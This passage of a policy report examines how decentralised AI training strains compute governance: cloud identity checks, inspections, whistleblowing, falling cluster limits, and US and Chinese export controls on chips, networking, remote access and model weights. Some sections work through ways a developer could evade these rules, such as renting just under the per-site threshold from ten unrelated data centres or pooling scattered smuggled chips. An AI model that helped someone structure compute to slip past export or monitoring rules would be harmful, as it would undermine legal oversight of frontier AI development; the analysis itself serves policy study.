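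To follow a divided job, the companies would have to pool their records, which would further reduce privacy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that they log all access and usage under each user's verified identity and open the logs to regulators. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. It also questions whether companies could lawfully and profitably monitor customers' activity on the scale required.

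Cloud checks would not cover computers that people own, so they would miss a network of home PCs. But they might reveal more of today's decentralised runs than the word "volunteer" suggests. Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips for Orion-100B, and the typical machine in Pluralis's run looked more like a rented server than a home PC.

#### Inspectors, insiders and accountants

Inspections work best at large sites. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and a government could do much the same at its biggest data centres. By contrast, officials would have needed 176 trips to visit every outside operator in Pluralis's run, all to examine about as much computing power as 20 H100s. The treaty would therefore forbid countries from spreading their chips across more sites than inspectors could visit.

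Inspectors also need to know which sites to visit, and insiders may be the best people to tell them. Scher and colleagues note that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, including researchers, technicians and suppliers. A company that spread its chips over many small sites would still need people to buy, install and repair them. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few defences that do not depend on the size of each site.

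Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Someone who contributes a computer to a training run is not an employee. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, which might suit contributors better.

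Financial tracing is most useful against a single rich developer. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 19,000 H100s, which would cost about $600 million, scaling up from the price Scher and colleagues give for 16. Spending on that scale leaves invoices, customs entries and bank transfers, even if the chips end up in hundreds of buildings. A run that uses gaming cards thousands of people already own requires no such purchases. If a token network pays those people, the payments are usually visible on a public blockchain, but the account holders' names are not.

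These methods work much better together than separately. A registry can show that a company bought more chips than it declared, the company's accounts can show where it pays rent, and an inspector can then visit. A developer trying to keep a large operation secret for months would risk being discovered this way.

### How long these defences will work

Better algorithms will make any fixed limit on clusters less effective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. To keep the same abilities out of unmonitored clusters, governments would have to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than two after two years. In just over four years, the limit would fall to the computing power of a single RTX 4090, and the rule would apply to gaming computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those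 would be wrong even if it were possible.

Barnett gives estimates of this progress from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the fastest rate, the limit would reach a single gaming card in little more than a year. The range is so wide that nobody can say with confidence how long a particular limit would last.

For this reason, the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient AI. Barnett's version of the plan explicitly includes research that advances distributed training. A ban would stop valuable work along with anything that might help someone evade the rules. For example, Google DeepMind developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to keep a run going when chips fail, which is useful to any company with a large data centre.

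Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classes distributed training as difficult to reverse because methods remain available once published. Hardware that has spread to many owners is also difficult to recover. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they have decided whether to restrict AI. The proposals include finding existing stocks of chips, building permanent location checks into new ones, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying it.

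The last suggestion conflicts with the case for decentralisation. It would keep chips in a few large data centres where officials can watch them, which would strengthen the companies whose power Long and Nous Research want to reduce. Someone who fears concentrated power more than uncontrolled AI would have good reason to reject it.

Ansari rates the safeguards that a treaty would need most, such as secure meters and proof of how a model was trained, among the least mature. Scher and colleagues think that fitting safeguards to existing chips could take one or two years if governments already know where the chips are, compared with the four years Ansari allows for new chips to spread. Both forecasts draw on the same 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, so they are not independent. Scher and colleagues, Barnett and Rahman all work at the same institute, which favours strict limits.

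Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring may be unnecessary for rules that rely on legal liability or on companies' safety reports. The European and Californian laws are mainly rules of this kind.

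## Export controls on chips and networking

Export controls limit which chips a country can buy, while compute thresholds apply to people who already have chips. A developer who spreads a training run over a hundred sites may be able to hide it, but still has to obtain chips for every site. In principle, dispersal should therefore be a much smaller problem for export controls than for a rule that counts the chips in one building.

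The United States imposes the most important controls. In October 2022 the Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as slowing China's military modernisation, including its use of AI models to design weapons. The equipment controls extend to ASML's most advanced lithography machines, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. Without those machines, China has much more difficulty making replacements for the chips it cannot import. The control list also has a separate entry for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

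The limits on chips apply however a buyer arranges them, but BIS's 2022 rule also introduced a limit on supercomputers that does depend on the arrangement. Under this limit, even a less powerful chip can need a licence if the exporter knows that it will go into a Chinese supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer partly by its size, as a machine that performs at least 100 petaflops at double precision within 41,600 cubic feet. Spreading the same machine over several buildings could take it outside the definition. An H100 would still need a licence, because the limits on chips cover it wherever in China it goes.

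### From link speed to performance density

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Akin Gump, *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*). Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reduced traffic between servers, partly by sending each token to experts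 on no more than four servers. The chips were all in one cluster, so this wasn't dispersed training, but it showed that a capable developer could work around slower links.

In October 2023, BIS removed link speed from the criteria and added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the change was meant to stop buyers from getting round the controls by using more, smaller chips. A chip now falls under the main control if it exceeds either the old performance limit or the new density limit (Squire Patton Boggs, *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). A second tier covers less powerful chips, and Export Compliance Daily gives the figures for it.

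| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Second tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Suppose a company designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000. If the chip has an area of 500 square millimetres, its density is 6 and it falls into the top tier. At 1,000 square millimetres, the density is 3, which puts it in the second tier. To escape both tiers, the company would have to spread the same computing power over more than 1,875 square millimetres, which is more than twice the area of an H100. Buyers can still combine many unrestricted chips, but they have to pay for a lot of extra silicon.

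Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, according to Akin Gump. The RTX 4090, a gaming card that many people used in Pluralis's public run, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is not exempt. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip, the H20, to fit just under the 2023 limits. It has about 15% of an H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made interconnect bandwidth a criterion again, less than two years after BIS had dropped it.

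### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to sell some powerful chips to China. BIS will consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which it previously presumed it would refuse (Federal Register, 2026). The Nvidia H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory, is below both limits. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

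The conditions cap exports of a product to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Under the cap, a manufacturer that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could send up to 500,000 to China, which is more than the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents in the largest data centre at the end of 2025. Licensing decisions of this size could change China's training capacity far more than an improvement in synchronisation methods would.

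In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips. Until then, a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country's data centre, because the controls covered shipping chips but generally not letting someone use them over the internet. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

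The same rule extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also makes it harder for some foreign chip designers to prove to a factory that their designs are not for restricted AI chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as a total TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s. At 30% of their 8-bit speed, these could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. That is slightly more compute than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, and about eight times the amount used to train Covenant-72B.

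### What dispersal adds to a limited stock of chips

Low-communication training is most useful to a country whose chips are scattered. Suppose a country has 200,000 H100s, with 10,000 at each of 20 sites. If it can train only within a site, its largest run uses 10,000 chips. If each site instead trains one copy of the model and the copies are synchronised rarely, Epoch AI's rough rule implies that the country needs about 1.8 times as much compute to get the same model. The 200,000 chips would then be equivalent to about 110,000 in a single data centre, 11 times as many as at any one site.

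Decentralised training exposes a weakness in export controls. Smugglers might deliver chips in small batches to many buyers, and several companies might each own too few for a large run, but training methods that cope with slow links and mixed hardware would let them pool their chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists such pooling and diversion through third countries among the things that export controls are assumed to prevent but provide no means of checking. Chip registries and location checks could help with diversion, but would not stop people from combining chips they hold legally.

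However, pooling does not add chips to the country's stock. In the example, a rival with 200,000 chips in one place could still do nearly twice as much useful training, and one with 2 million could do far more. A shortage of chips may make a country under export controls desperate enough to accept the waste, but the same shortage makes the waste more damaging.

Weaker chips could form a useful medium-sized network, but using them to reach the frontier would be very wasteful. The T4s in SWARM's main experiment have a TPP of about 1,040, below every limit in the 2023 rule. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes about 15 T4s, which draw up to 1,050 watts compared with 700 for the H100. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 1.5 million T4s instead of 100,000 H100s, even if the T4s lost no additional time to communication.

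Kryś and colleagues expect chip controls to stay relevant, mainly because dispersed training needs at least as many chips as ordinary training. They add that fast memory is another constraint, because it often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

The argument for export controls is strong when they aim to keep a rival behind, but weaker when they aim to keep it below a fixed level of AI capability, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to reach that level.

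### Renting from many data centres

Dispersed training may be a bigger problem for the new remote-access rule than for the limits on shipping chips, because the remote-access threshold applies to each data centre separately. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated foreign data centres. The chips rented from each would have a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, just under the limit. Together, the 7,000 chips could perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. After Epoch AI's penalty for using ten copies of the model, the model would be about as good as one trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place, which is roughly the scale of GPT-4.

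BIS anticipated part of this problem. The limit also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Ten data centers run by one cloud company might well meet that description, but it is less clear whether data centers run by ten competitors would meet it merely because their customer's software exchanges updates every half hour.

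The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, and for export control purposes "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. But an operator who carefully checks a customer may still not know that the customer also rents chips from nine other operators. Detecting this kind of compute structuring would require operators to share records. A lower threshold would make structuring more expensive, but it would also cover many more ordinary customers.

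### Would limits on networking help?

Training needs a lot of communication, which makes networking equipment a tempting target for export controls. Kryś and colleagues think that links between sites now matter less, and suggest that controls could focus more on the links inside a node and on the bandwidth and latency of chip memory. This distinction makes sense because DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the traffic between complete copies of a model, but not the traffic among the several chips that each copy usually needs.

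Such limits probably wouldn't achieve much on their own. BIS tried one in 2022 and replaced it a year later. DeepSeek's success with the H800 suggests that engineers can adapt to moderately slower links inside a server. Pipelines of single chips don't need fast internal links at all. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, for example, reached about half the speed that its developer expected from chips in one place. Ordinary data centres also need fast networking for work unrelated to AI, so a broad limit would inconvenience many people.

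Even so, losing half the speed of a limited stock of chips is a serious setback. A limit on internal links could therefore be a useful supplement to a limit on chips, though a poor replacement for it.

A limit on memory speed is harder to work around than a limit on network speed. To produce one token, a chip has to read all the model's active weights from memory. For a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, that is 64 gigabytes. An H200, with memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, can do this at most 75 times a second. Processing many requests together lets them share each read, but slow memory still makes it more expensive to run a model or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is also the stage of training that suits scattered machines best, so a limit on memory speed would affect dispersed training at the stage where a limit on network speed would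 affect it least.

The January rule uses memory bandwidth for this purpose, but its limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second is high enough to allow a chip with considerably faster memory than the H20 had.

### Training across data centres in China

In 2024 Patrick Moorhead, an American industry analyst, said that China had trained a single generative AI model across several data centres with different types of chip. The claim was widely repeated, but he had heard it in a private conversation and published no details of the model, so nobody could check its size, its quality or the distance between the sites.

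The published experiments are easier to assess but much smaller. *Nebula-I* (Xiang and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu, describes pre-training a multilingual language model on two remote clusters joined by slow links. The software could combine GPUs with NPUs, another type of AI chip. Dong and colleagues also list Holmes, a Chinese system for joining clusters that use different networking hardware. The largest model tested on Holmes had 7.5 billion parameters and ran on 64 A100s, which have about as much computing power as 20 H100s.

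This work shows that Chinese researchers have studied the problem for years and understand the methods, but not that anyone in China has trained a frontier model across distant sites. It is plausible that someone has, since American companies already do this, and Chinese companies have an additional reason to try it if their chips are scattered or of different types.

Dong and colleagues, most of whom work in China, write that bandwidth between distant clusters or data centres can fall to a few hundred megabits per second. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 required 1.7 gigabits per second even when synchronising only every 300 steps. Compression could close much of that gap, and a large company could lease faster lines. Limited bandwidth is therefore unlikely to stop a well-funded Chinese developer.

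### What a foreign participant receives

In a permissionless training run, an American organiser might unknowingly be working with people in China or Iran. Whether this breaks export rules depends on what crosses the border.

The closest official guidance is an advisory opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) on grid computing, in which customers run programs on scattered computers of different types. The Bureau concluded that supplying computing power is not an export, because the supplier does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Sending someone controlled software, or giving them technical instructions that are not public, would be an export. Software that is already publicly available falls outside the rules.

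BIS reaffirmed this view of remote computing in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this view but does not abolish it. Lawyers disagree with the government about what the law was before the rule. Wiley writes that the controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access, and Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers.

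**Software.** Someone who downloads open-source training software receives nothing controlled. Private advice about how to make it work could be different.

Participants in Covenant-72B held the whole model during training, and Covenant AI later published its weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that controlled exports of closed weights, meaning weights the developer had not published. The rule applied only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, far more than any decentralised run has used. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the special classification for weights, so a future run that keeps its weights secret, as Pluralis plans to do, would not need a licence under that classification either.

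People who join a training run lend it computing power, so a contributor in China is not using American chips remotely in the ordinary sense. The contributor may benefit from other people's chips by receiving the finished model, but anyone who downloads published weights gets the same benefit without contributing.

The legal risk is greater if the organiser is Chinese and the contributors are elsewhere, because the contributors are then supplying computing power to a company covered by the new rule. Covenant-72B's whole network had a TPP of about 4.8 million, which is 40% of the threshold, and a server with eight B200s reaches only 2.4% of it. A run of that size would stay below the threshold even if BIS treated all the machines as linked data centres, which seems unlikely for computers in people's homes.

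Whether or not the training run itself is legal, someone in China who joins it with a server full of B200s may be using chips that another person exported illegally.

Two other restrictions could apply to an organiser or contributor. Americans need a licence for services they know will directly help certain foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, even if the service involves no export. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that the Treasury may require its own licence for dealings with certain countries or people. Paying anonymous contributors in tokens is therefore riskier than letting them download software, because the organiser cannot tell who is being paid. The 2009 opinion concerned a company with customers, so applying it to volunteers who train a model together is an inference.

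### China's draft controls

China is also moving to restrict its own AI exports. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying a covered model overseas, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

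Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

For decentralised training, the exemption probably matters more than the list. A Chinese contributor who runs public code to help train a model with published weights would do little that requires a licence. A Chinese company could need permission to share an unpublished method for training across clusters, or to place layers of a restricted model on machines in other countries. American rules also do not control publicly available software, so under both systems the runs that publish the most are the easiest to join across borders.
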